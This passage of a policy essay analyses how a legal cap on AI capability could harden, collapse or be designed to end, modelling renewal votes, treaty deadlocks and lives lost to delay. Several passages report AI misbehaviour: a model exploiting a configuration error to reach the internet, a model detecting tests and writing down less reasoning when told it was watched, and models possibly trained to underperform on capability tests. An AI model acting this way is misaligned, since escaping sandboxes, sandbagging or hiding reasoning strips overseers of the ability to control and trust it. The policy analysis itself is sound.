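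It is less certain that lifting a cap would become more dangerous every year, because safety research would continue too. Suppose that lifting it immediately carries a 10% risk of disaster, that research cuts this risk by 8% a year, and that each doubling of the jump raises it by 15%. After twenty years, the risk is about 6% if only chips get cheaper, and about 15% if methods also improve at a quarter of their normal pace. Barnett's argument therefore depends on the overhang growing faster than researchers can compensate for it, and he offers no evidence that it would.

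### How people can postpone a decision forever

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which is mainly about how long people alive today should want to wait, offers another explanation for a lasting pause. It lists more than a dozen ways a pause could do harm. In the last, a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or governments keep extending it without ever formally making it permanent.

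Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Suppose lifting a cap immediately causes 10 units of harm to society through risk and disruption, and brings 15 units of benefit later. Suppose also that people count anything after this year at half its value. To them, lifting the cap now is worth 0.5 × 15 − 10 = −2.5, while lifting it next year is worth 0.5 × (15 − 10) = +2.5. They sincerely decide to lift it next year, but when next year comes, they do the same calculation and postpone it again.

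The same thing can happen even if every individual is consistent. Healthy 50-year-old officials might prefer to wait twenty years for a safer system. Twenty years later they have retired, and another group of healthy 50-year-olds makes the same choice. People who are very old or very ill lose most from waiting, but they seldom make the decision.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably keep superintelligence from being postponed forever, so he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. He compares three kinds of pause on the same basis. A pause by the leading developer alone is the least likely to become permanent, because it ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and is more likely to last too long if a mass movement against AI brought it about than if officials adopted it to deal with a practical problem.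 A tightly enforced global prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because developers could not continue anywhere else. Bostrom gives no probabilities, and he ranks the options differently on other dangers. For example, a national moratorium that exempts military projects could push AI development into them, which a verified global ban might avoid.

### Why a cap might break first

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett also argues that a pause would be very hard to sustain. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, although most would gain from doing so, because a country that doesn't cooperate attracts other countries' money. The reward for breaking an AI pause would be much larger. He suggests that a country that broke it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He therefore thinks a pause would probably require a global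 police state to last more than a few decades.

Falling costs make this worse. Barnett calculated in 2023, from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, that developers might eventually train human-level AI for about $1 million at that year's prices. An international ban on making chips could raise their price, but not for long. If the ban made chips eleven times as expensive, and prices then kept halving every two to three years, they would return to their original level in seven to ten years.

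The progress that makes legislators afraid to lift a cap also makes it cheaper for others to break it. The table of overhangs shows that if methods improved at a quarter of their old pace, a secret project that would cost $1 billion when the cap begins would cost about $6 million after ten years.

In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander doubts that governments would do what a long pause required. Voters who dislike AI might support a ban, he argues, but not once it interfered with their laptops and gaming computers. When he cut the computing power available to AI in an online forecasting tool, he could delay the predicted arrival of transformative AI only from 2040 to 2070. A commenter on Barnett's post similarly argued that people and governments would almost certainly abandon the pause before they accepted a police state.

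Opponents of a pause often point to nuclear weapons. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, notes that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised five nuclear powers. Supporters can reply that four is a small number in more than half a century. But an AI treaty might have to do better, because a single country with superintelligence could defeat its purpose.

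### Stopping a technology without a police state

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks people underestimate ordinary regulation. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. This happened because regulators made reactors too expensive, and the rest of the economy kept growing, but that person might have expected a war, an economic collapse or a police state.

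Heninger collects other examples. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research on deliberately changing the climate, known as geoengineering. Regulators have almost eliminated trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In China, the authorities arrested a researcher who had edited the genes of human embryos that became babies. Heninger also includes a failure, the Soviet Union's development of biological weapons after it signed treaties against them.

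Heninger explains the successes by arguing that most innovation in an industry happens in a few places that are hard to build up. If regulators shut down one of them, the work often stops instead of moving abroad. Copying a finished technology is much easier than inventing one, so governments find it easier to prevent a technology from appearing than from spreading. He thinks AI is in some ways easier to regulate than other technologies, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. He also expects a long pause to drive money and talent into other industries, which would slow the progress that makes cheating cheaper.

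His examples show that such a halt is possible, but not how often one works, because he looked for technologies that people had stopped. American nuclear power also had problems besides regulation. And unlike the halt he describes, a cap at human level would leave a rich industry in place. Companies would keep buying chips to run the permitted systems and pay researchers to make those systems cheaper. The systems might do some of that research themselves. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the speed-up to AI.

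Heninger also argued in 2023 that politicians could not tell AI's promised profits from the hype around other technologies. That is harder to believe now that investors have put $81 billion into Anthropic's stock market listing, the largest on record.

Barnett and Heninger disagree less than their titles suggest. AI Impacts reports that Barnett thinks existing institutions might hold AI back for 50 years by tightening regulation, but that a 1,000-year pause would need more drastic measures. Heninger's evidence covers about 50 years. Someone who supports a ten-year cap should worry about a 50-year pause as well as a 1,000-year one.

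Alexander compares AI with housing. He suggests that people a century ago would have said California would need a police state to effectively ban new houses, yet it has come close without one. In an email reproduced in *Pause For Thought*, Barnett replied that a housing ban can tolerate exceptions, whereas banning AI in the United States achieves little if somebody can train it in Switzerland. Alexander still thought that "maybe" annoying rules could delay AI for decades.

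Barnett is right that a leaky cap on AI would not work, but it could still remain law. A cautious country might give up the benefits of stronger AI for years while developers elsewhere carried on. It would probably repeal the cap if it saw a rival about to overtake it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who also took part in the debate, warned that the United States might end a pause early for this reason. Developers would then rush to use the overhang at a particularly bad time.

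### Why a cap that holds is harder to end

Bostrom's ranking implies a trade-off for supporters of a temporary cap, because the conditions that make the cap easy to enforce also remove the pressures that would end it. In the invented example below, the danger lasts 15 years. After that, lawmakers have a 5% chance each year of lifting the cap, or 20% if they respond well to evidence.

| Cap | Yearly chance that somebody breaks it | Chance that it lasts while needed | If it does, chance that it is still in force 20 years later |
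|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly enforced | 8% | 29% | 7% |
| Strongly enforced | 1% | 86% | 29% |
| Strongly enforced, responsive lawmakers | 1% | 86% | 1% |

Strong enforcement makes the cap about three times as likely to last as long as it should, and about four times as likely to last too long. The last row shows that supporters can avoid a permanent cap without accepting weak enforcement. The cap lasts too long because lawmakers are slow to lift it, and weak enforcement hides that problem only by making the cap collapse.

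Some people think governments could enforce a cap on AI very well. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, cites a paper he co-wrote that estimates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing AI chips. The paper proposes making chips that can run approved models but cannot train new ones. This would reduce the overhang, because developers would have fewer chips to train on when the cap ended. But lifting the cap would then do little until manufacturers made training chips again, so there would be a long and expensive recovery instead of a dangerous jump. Krueger wants a moratorium that is immediate, indefinite and international, which is close to the kind Bostrom considers most likely to become permanent.

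### Company pauses in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

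On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then, so the final length was still unknown in early December. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects have continued. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei called a general pause on AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He described six weeks as substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

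Both pauses are of Bostrom's first kind. A company with a lead of a few months would lose it by stopping for years, so neither case is good evidence about a legal cap that binds every company. OpenAI also had an exit condition that it could test and meet by itself. Checking whether agents can escape from a particular computer system is much easier than checking whether a future superintelligence would be safe.

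Company pauses are also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. It accepts that something changed, because the company disclosed the delay to investors in October and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A rival government would need better evidence before pausing too.

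### The politics of a cap in the United States

In September, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for the industry to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea two days later, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal to the rivalry with China. The administration has since asked companies for better controls instead. On 3 December it agreed with six of them on dates for hiring outside auditors and setting up internal safeguards (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*), but none of the milestones limits how capable a model can be.

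Voters are more worried than the president. In an October poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said that it was developing too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats thought it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

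Krueger, who campaigns for a pause on AI, concludes that Americans want a pause on AI itself, and notes that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. But people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or their electricity bills. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey in which very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted it slowed down, but most also thought that the United States had to develop it faster than China. It would be difficult to do both without an agreement with China.

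A federal cap would also be hard to pass. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump could veto whatever passed. If Congress adopted a cap with no expiry date, the same rules would later make it hard to repeal. Bostrom's warning about mass movements would also apply, since a cap is now more likely to come from popular anger at AI companies than from a technical decision by officials.

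### Which mechanisms carry over

The historical pattern most likely to repeat is that new reasons for a limit replace the original one, as they did with genetically modified crops in Switzerland. Barnett expects people who fear for their jobs to defend a pause on AI in the same way. About eight in ten Americans in the October poll said it was very important for the government to protect workers, roughly as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Even if researchers solved alignment completely, those workers would have as much reason to fear for their jobs as before, perhaps more.

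A global cap on AI would also cause a severe lack of evidence. Nobody could build the systems whose safety is in question, so no country could learn from a neighbour's experience. Researchers could still study human-level systems, which would give them more evidence than the opponents of many past caps had. But Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can examine the actual system, and a cap at human level would prevent them from doing so.

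Fear of blame would work differently under a national cap than it does at the FDA. Patients who die waiting for a drug are hard to identify, but it would be obvious if China overtook the United States, so officials who kept a cap too long could expect to be blamed. A global cap would remove that pressure because no country would pull ahead, and the people harmed by the delay would again be patients who are hard to identify.

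The loss of skills and suppliers would matter less for AI than it did for nuclear power, because most of the AI industry could keep working under a cap at human level. The loss would matter more if governments also shut down the production of training chips.

The response of AI companies is the hardest to predict. In Coate and Morris's model, firms defend a rule after they have invested in adapting to it. Companies that earned their money from human-level systems might well want protection from a superintelligence that could make those systems worthless. But each might also hope to build one first. A company that thought it was ahead would probably lobby to lift the cap, while one that had fallen behind would have more reason to keep it.

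## How a cap on AI could be made to end

People who propose a pause on AI usually explain in detail how governments would start and enforce it, but say much less about how governments would end it.

The open letter of March 2023 called on developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months", according to Nautilus. That wording sets a minimum length and no maximum, though people remember it as a six-month pause. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues quote that statement and draft a treaty to put such a ban into effect. They work at the Machine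 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence.

Three more proposals followed in 2026. In August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas it had put together in about a week. In September Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown. In October more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which manufacturers would switch to making the chips described earlier, which can run approved models but not train new ones.

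| Proposal | Length | Exit condition | Who decides | If they can't agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | At least six months | No test for resuming | AI companies | Not stated |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Open-ended | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated | Ban stays |
| MIRI draft treaty | Unlimited, perhaps decades | Suggestions only | US and China, by consensus | Halt stays |
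| AI Futures Project | About a year if the US acts alone | Regulators have rules under which training can resume | US government, using outside assessors | Average of the assessors' estimates |
| Amodei | A year or two | Safety work catches up | Companies, then governments | Each company does as it likes |
| Hardwired pause | About ten years | None in its authors' article | US and China | Not stated |

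The MIRI draft would be the hardest to end. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but any change would need the agreement of every member of an Executive Council. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either country alone could keep the halt in force. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to hand over its large clusters of AI chips or make them unusable. The other members could still use force against its AI facilities if it seemed to be building superintelligence. By contrast, a country that leaves the 1963 test ban treaty gives three months' notice and is then free to test.

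Amodei's plan would be the easiest to end. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports that he wants independent monitors in AI companies, safety standards shared among democracies, and a way to make Chinese developers comply. He aims to slow progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. That aim doesn't establish when a company should speed up again.

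The ten-year figure for the hardwired pause is an estimate of how long the pause could hold, not how long safety research needs. Three of the researchers, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that it could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. More efficient training would let someone violate the pause with fewer chips. They don't name a finding that would end the pause sooner. Krueger, another co-author, wants an indefinite moratorium, so the researchers don't all regard ten years as the endpoint.

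### The complaint about missing exit criteria

In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on AI systems that could build their own successors. Hahn, a professor of information systems in Singapore, responded in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* by asking, "a pause toward what, exactly?" He wanted to know what alignment research would have to achieve before development resumed, how well people would have to understand how a model works internally, and who would check. He noted that Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges, but that it specified none of these.

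Hahn describes the report as a call for a worldwide pause, which overstates it. In the passage quoted in *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026), Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world "to have the option" to slow down or pause, and promised research on how developers could verify that others had stopped. A company that asks for an option has less of an obligation to explain how a pause would end than one that asks for a pause. But if nobody works out the ending beforehand, people will have to negotiate it during the pause, when many of them will have a stake in the outcome.

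Scher and colleagues, who support a pause, suggest some conditions for lifting it, including an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and controls on misuse. They add that governments might also want to deal with unemployment or concentrated power first, and they leave the details open. They argue that the treaty should allow for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. A five-year pause might reduce the risk a lot and still be too short, they say, while a treaty that allows for decades can end early if leaders decide a shorter halt is enough. Under their draft treaty, though, the halt could end early only if the United States and China both agreed.

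Another reply is that a pause is a stopgap. A commenter on Belrose's 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* objected that it was unfair to treat the pause as a temporary measure by a few countries, when supporters meant it to last until stronger international regulation was ready. The two differ, although another participant couldn't see how. A pause that lasts until regulations are ready can end once governments write them, which they can do by themselves, as American officials did when they ended the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research. The AI Futures Project also describes its pause as a stopgap until regulators can enforce rules that let training resume. The drawback is that a stopgap ends when the rules exist, even if they are bad.

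Drafters could decide today who will judge the evidence for ending the cap, when those judges must vote, and whether a deadlock keeps the cap or ends it. Their best excuse for vagueness, that nobody yet knows which kind of safety research will work, applies only to the technical test. California's law on nuclear waste shows what can happen when drafters guess at such a test.

### An expiry date or a safety condition

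A fixed expiry date guards against keeping a cap that isn't needed, but it may lift the cap before anyone understands the danger. Lifting the cap only once a safety condition is met avoids that, but researchers may never meet the condition. The size of this tradeoff depends on how quickly research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a version of this problem. A developer divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a rival can't overtake the developer. Development starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms the best human experts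 at nearly everything. This would take 18 months at full speed, so the final stage is due within 30 months.

In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without further safety research. To meet the ceiling, researchers have to halve the danger about 5.8 times, since 2 to the power of 5.8 is roughly 57. With all the developer's computing power, each halving takes about 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months using unrounded figures. The table extends this calculation to other rates of progress.

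| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's scenario | Least time needed | Could the regulator keep both promises? |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 9 months | Possibly |
| The same | 17 months | Possibly |
| 57% | 30 months | Only just, if at all |
| Half | 34 months | No |
| A quarter | 69 months | No |

Even in the better rows, the answer is only "possibly", because the developer also needs computing power to build the models. If safety research turns out to be half as productive as in the scenario, the regulator has to break its promise on either the safety standard (if the cap has a fixed expiry date) or the deadline (if the cap has a safety condition).

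Gan finds that a developer could keep both promises by doing safety research first and then repeating the development it would otherwise have done. In one version, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. But the regulator must have good evidence beforehand that safety research is productive enough. The figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, including its estimate of 75%, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a forecast.

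By the same arithmetic, the second year in Amodei's "year or two" would give the regulator 42 months instead of 30. The lowest productivity at which both promises might hold would then fall from 57% of Gan's figure to 41%. If the true figure is 25%, even the second year would not be enough.

### Conditions that people could meet

Researchers could meet some of the proposed safety conditions, but probably not all. They could build a long record of solving alignment problems on the systems that a cap permits. They would find it much harder to agree that their methods work on superintelligence, because nobody could build anything close to it under the cap. The 2025 statement also requires public support, which people might withhold out of fear for their jobs, however safe the technology has become.

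Safety tests may not give a clear answer either. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. About half the time, the model detected that researchers were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety if the model has detected the test. OpenAI released Astra after the testers told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

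The AI Futures Project prefers a rule that doesn't require proof. A company could keep training as long as outside assessors put its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below a limit, such as 1% a month. The group itself points out that this is a very high risk to accept. But regulators could apply the rule without waiting for scientists to agree, because they would use a weighted average of the assessors' estimates.

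Averaging is also biased toward high estimates. One very worried assessor can outweigh two relaxed ones, however low their estimates are, but a relaxed assessor can pull the average down only so far because no estimate can fall below zero. Suppose three assessors with equal weight estimate the monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.4% and 2.7%. The average is 1.1%, so the company has to slow down, although two of the three think the risk is well within the limit. If two assessors say 2% and the third says zero, the average is 1.3% and the company still has to slow down. Using the middle estimate would remove this bias, but it would also ignore a lone assessor who had spotted a real danger.

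### A combined design

A cap could combine an expiry date with a safety finding. In an invented example, a legislature with 100 members caps AI at human level on four terms.

- The cap lasts four years at a time.
- Legislators may vote to renew it only if an independent panel has published a finding that the next level of capability is dangerous, or that it cannot tell.
- The first renewal needs 51 votes, the second 60, and each later one 70.
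- If the cap isn't renewed, the permitted level of capability rises by one step. Legislators can also raise it early with 51 votes.

Suppose 65 members want to keep the cap unless the panel finds the next step safe. In the last row of the table, one rule changes, so that a renewal needs only 51 votes whenever the panel has found danger.

| Exit rule | Panel finds the next step safe in year 2 | Evidence stays mixed | Safety tests keep failing |
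|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year expiry, no renewal | Cap ends in year 4 | Cap ends in year 4 | Cap ends in year 4 |
| Safety condition only | Cap stays until somebody certifies every level as safe | Cap stays | Cap stays |
| Combined design | Up one step by year 4 | Up one step in year 12 | Up one step in year 12 |
| Combined design, 51 votes if the panel finds danger | Up one step by year 4 | Up one step in year 12 | Cap stays |

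If the panel finds the next step safe in year 2, legislators can raise the limit at once. If they do nothing, it rises in year 4 anyway, so doing nothing delays the increase by two years at most. They also can't renew the cap for a new reason, as Swiss politicians did with the limit on modified crops. To keep it in order to protect jobs, for example, they would have to pass a separate law and defend it on those grounds.

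If the evidence is mixed, the 65 supporters win the votes in years 4 and 8 but lose in year 12, when they need 70. Researchers therefore have twelve years to settle the question, after which a minority of 31 can raise the limit. Someone who thinks doubt alone justifies a ban on superintelligence will reasonably reject this design. But under a safety condition, the same doubt would keep the cap in place forever.

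Under the original design, the votes are the same as before even if safety tests keep failing. In year 12, a minority can therefore raise the limit to a level that the panel has just found dangerous. The design in the last row fixes this by requiring larger majorities only when the evidence is unclear. The cap then stays as long as the tests fail and half the legislature supports it.

The fix puts more pressure on the panel, because supporters of the cap would want it to report danger and opponents would want it to report doubt. Long fixed appointments would help, as would publishing the test results so that outsiders can check them. The design also needs a rule for what happens if the panel doesn't report. When the US government disbanded its ethics board in 1980, the ban on funding embryo research stayed in force. In this design, disbanding the panel would prevent renewal, so the limit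 would rise by one step at the end of the term. That gives opponents a reason to cut the panel's budget. A single automatic one-year extension would give the government time to appoint a new panel.

The panel also needs a new system to test, and a cap would normally forbid anyone to build one. The proposal for a hardwired pause includes "scientific preserves", internationally run sites where researchers could still use training chips for declared, open work. The panel could examine a new system there before legislators allowed companies to build one. But if the danger starts as soon as somebody trains or runs the system, the accident would happen in the preserve, a risk that working in small steps reduces but does not remove.

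Defining each step by the computing power used in training would be simplest, but such a limit loosens as AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of the same size would, after four years, produce a model that once needed 81 times as much computing. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would also restrict research on AI methods. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure what models can do, for example with an index that combines many tests. Companies might train their models to do badly on those tests, although the group thinks auditors could usually detect this.

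### When two governments have to agree

A rising majority means little in a treaty that depends on two countries. If either the United States or China refuses to continue, the cap will fail however smaller states vote. What happens in a deadlock therefore matters even more in a treaty than in a national legislature.

Suppose two countries have agreed to a cap, and at each review each has an independent 80% chance of wanting to continue it. If the cap stays unless both agree to end it, as in MIRI's draft, it has a 96% chance of surviving each review. If it expires unless both agree to renew it, the chance is 64%. With the same preferences, the cap's chance of surviving three reviews is 88% under the first rule and 26% under the second.

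Real governments would respond to some of the same evidence, so the gap would probably be smaller. A government that wanted to leave might also break the treaty instead of waiting for permission. Fithian and Holliday's plan, as described in their interview with Nautilus, assumes that both countries want to pause if each can verify that the other is pausing. That assumption no longer holds if one of them changes its mind and the treaty still binds it.

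Governments could get some of the effect of a rising majority by making each term shorter than the last. After a four-year term, they might renew for three years, then two, then one. They would have to decide more often, and neither country could extend the cap for long by winning one argument. But either government could still threaten not to renew the cap in disputes about trade or Taiwan. A treaty could weaken that threat by raising the limit one step when a renewal fails, as in the design above, instead of ending the cap.

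### Waiting for the end date

If companies know what day a cap will end, they can prepare for it. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might spend a pause generating training data to use later, while their engineers keep making models more efficient. A company that cares only about when it can resume has no reason to do safety research, because the cap will end on the same day whether or not it does any.

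Renewal would work better if it depended on published findings. Companies that want the limit to rise would then have a reason to fund research that might persuade the panel. They would also have a reason to make their systems look safer than they are, so the panel should run its own tests.

Even honest preparation could lead to a rush. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples every year, and a developer with four times as much computing power does research twice as fast. If a developer waited a year and then went back to using half its computing power to develop stronger models, it would progress at twice its old pace. To keep to the old pace, it could use only an eighth of its computing power for that work after a one-year wait, or one thirty-second after a two-year wait.

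A regulator could include such limits in the rules for ending a cap. When the permitted capability rises, developers might at first have to reserve most of their computing power for customers and safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, though as a way to slow development, not specifically to end a pause. The method suits short pauses best, because after ten years of growth at that rate, the permitted share would be less than a millionth, which no auditor could enforce.

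### Restrictions built into chips

Even if a legislature repealed the law in a day, companies would need years to replace the chips. Under the hardwired pause, the old training chips would go out of use as manufacturers produced enough of the new kind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned existing AI chips and the factories that supply them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposed treaty would instead leave the chips in place under inspection, partly so that people could keep using today's AI, but a country that broke the treaty could then move faster.

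Suppose manufacturers need three years to produce training chips in quantity again. If the limit rises in year 4, developers can't take advantage of it until year 7. Manufacturers could avoid the delay by starting in year 1, but few would invest that early while legislators might still renew the cap. A government that expected a favourable finding could pay them to keep a small production line open, perhaps to supply the scientific preserves.

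The delay makes accidental expiry less dangerous when the restriction is in the hardware. If the cap lapsed because of an unrelated dispute in Congress or between governments, legislators would have three years to restore it before anyone could train a much stronger model, so they could safely choose shorter terms. With a purely legal cap, developers could start training the next morning, so the law should require a wait of several months between a failed renewal and the first permitted training run.

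## What people would lose if an AI cap never ended

Even a cap with a well-designed exit rule could outlast its purpose, so its supporters have to count the losses from both the planned delay and the chance that the cap lasts far longer. Both losses are easiest to estimate for people alive now.

Let F(t) be the share of them who will have died within t years, T the planned length of the cap, H its length if it hardens, and q the chance that it hardens. Suppose for the moment that superintelligence would have saved everyone who dies while the cap is in force. Then

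expected share who miss the benefits = (1 − q) × F(T) + q × F(H)

### A five-year cap with a one-in-five chance of hardening

F can be calculated from United Nations figures. GeoRank, a statistics website, republishes the UN life table for 2026, which shows how many newborns would reach each age if 2026 death rates never changed. About 93.9% would reach 30 and 49% would reach 80, so a 30-year-old has a 52% chance of living another 50 years. StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026) gives the number of people in each five-year age group. Applying the survival rates to each group and adding up the deaths gives the second column below. The last column uses only the crude death rate of 0.77%, which is the number of deaths in a year divided by the whole population.

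| Years | F(t) from the life table | People | F(t) from the crude death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9% | 320 million | 3.8% |
| 10 | 8.2% | 680 million | 7.4% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 1.5 billion | 14.3% |
| 50 | 56.6% | 4.7 billion | 31.9% |

Take a cap planned for 5 years, with a 20% chance that it hardens and lasts 50. The 20% is an assumption, chosen from within the range that Barnett thinks possible for a broader question. The expected share who miss the benefits is

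0.8 × 3.9% + 0.2 × 56.6% = 3.1% + 11.3% = 14.4%

or about 1.2 billion people. If the cap were certain to end on time, the loss would be 3.9%. The chance of hardening adds the other 10.5 percentage points, nearly three quarters of the total. It adds more than the planned delay costs whenever q is above about 7%. If a hardened cap never ended at all, F(H) would be 100% and the expected loss would be 23%.

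The crude death rate is good enough for estimating how many people alive today will die over five years, but bad for estimating it over fifty. The rate is low because births keep adding young people, who rarely die, to the population. The group of people alive today gains no new members, so it gets older every year and its death rate rises.

The life table errs slightly the other way because it leaves out future improvements in medicine. At 2026 death rates, about 1.9 billion people would be 65 or older in the late 2070s, but the United Nations projects 2.2 billion. The true F(50) may therefore be about 52%, which would lower the expected loss by only about one point.

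The average hides large differences by age.

| Age now | Chance of dying within 5 years | Chance of dying within 50 years | Expected chance of missing the benefits | Part of it due to hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 13% | 3% | 89% |
| 30 | 0.9% | 48% | 10% | 92% |
| 60 | 6% | Nearly 100% | 25% | 76% |
| 80 | 31% | 100% | 45% | 31% |

Young people would lose little from a five-year cap that ended on time. Almost all of their expected loss comes from the chance that the cap hardens and lasts fifty years. An 80-year-old would lose more from the planned five years than from that chance. An exit rule that always worked would still reduce the 80-year-old's loss by about 14 percentage points, compared with 9 for a 30-year-old, but this would be a much smaller share of the 80-year-old's total loss.

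### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom also considers only people alive now and asks how long they should want to wait for superintelligence. He thinks building it is more like having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease than playing Russian roulette, the comparison some writers use. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will eventually do so, and waiting for a better surgeon is also risky.

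Bostrom's figures depend on a large assumption about medicine, that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 today. If the only choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, building it gives people a longer expected life as long as (1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 is more than 40. They should therefore accept any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

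The choice is less stark if people can wait while research makes the technology safer. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fraction g each year. People die at a constant rate m₀ before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5% a year) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). The wait that gives the longest expected life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

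or no wait at all if the part in square brackets is 1 or less. Waiting pays for as long as another year of safety research saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away.

A constant death rate of 2.5% gives a reasonable average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years. At that rate, 12% of people alive today would die within five years, three times the figure from the life table. The last column below shows the same calculation with the UN death rates, which start at under 0.8% a year and rise as today's population ages.

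| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait at 2.5% deaths a year | Best wait at UN death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 28 years |
| 80% | 10% | 14 years | 19 years |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 6.1 years |

Both columns support Bostrom's main conclusion that long waits make sense when the starting risk is very high and research reduces it fairly slowly. If research is fast, the danger is soon small enough to accept, and if research achieves almost nothing, people usually gain little by waiting for it. But the more realistic death rates lengthen every nonzero wait in the table, in one case from eight months to nine years. A five-year cap that looks much too long in his simplest model can therefore be too short under those rates.

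Bostrom tries several other changes. Valuing later years less than earlier ones usually lengthens the best wait, because it reduces the value of a very long life. If life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, the best wait is shorter. Reluctance to gamble with one's life makes the best wait longer. He also argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour building superintelligence sooner, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

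### Why a short pause at the end often comes out best

In a more detailed model, Bostrom varies the pace of safety research over time. Before human-level AI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

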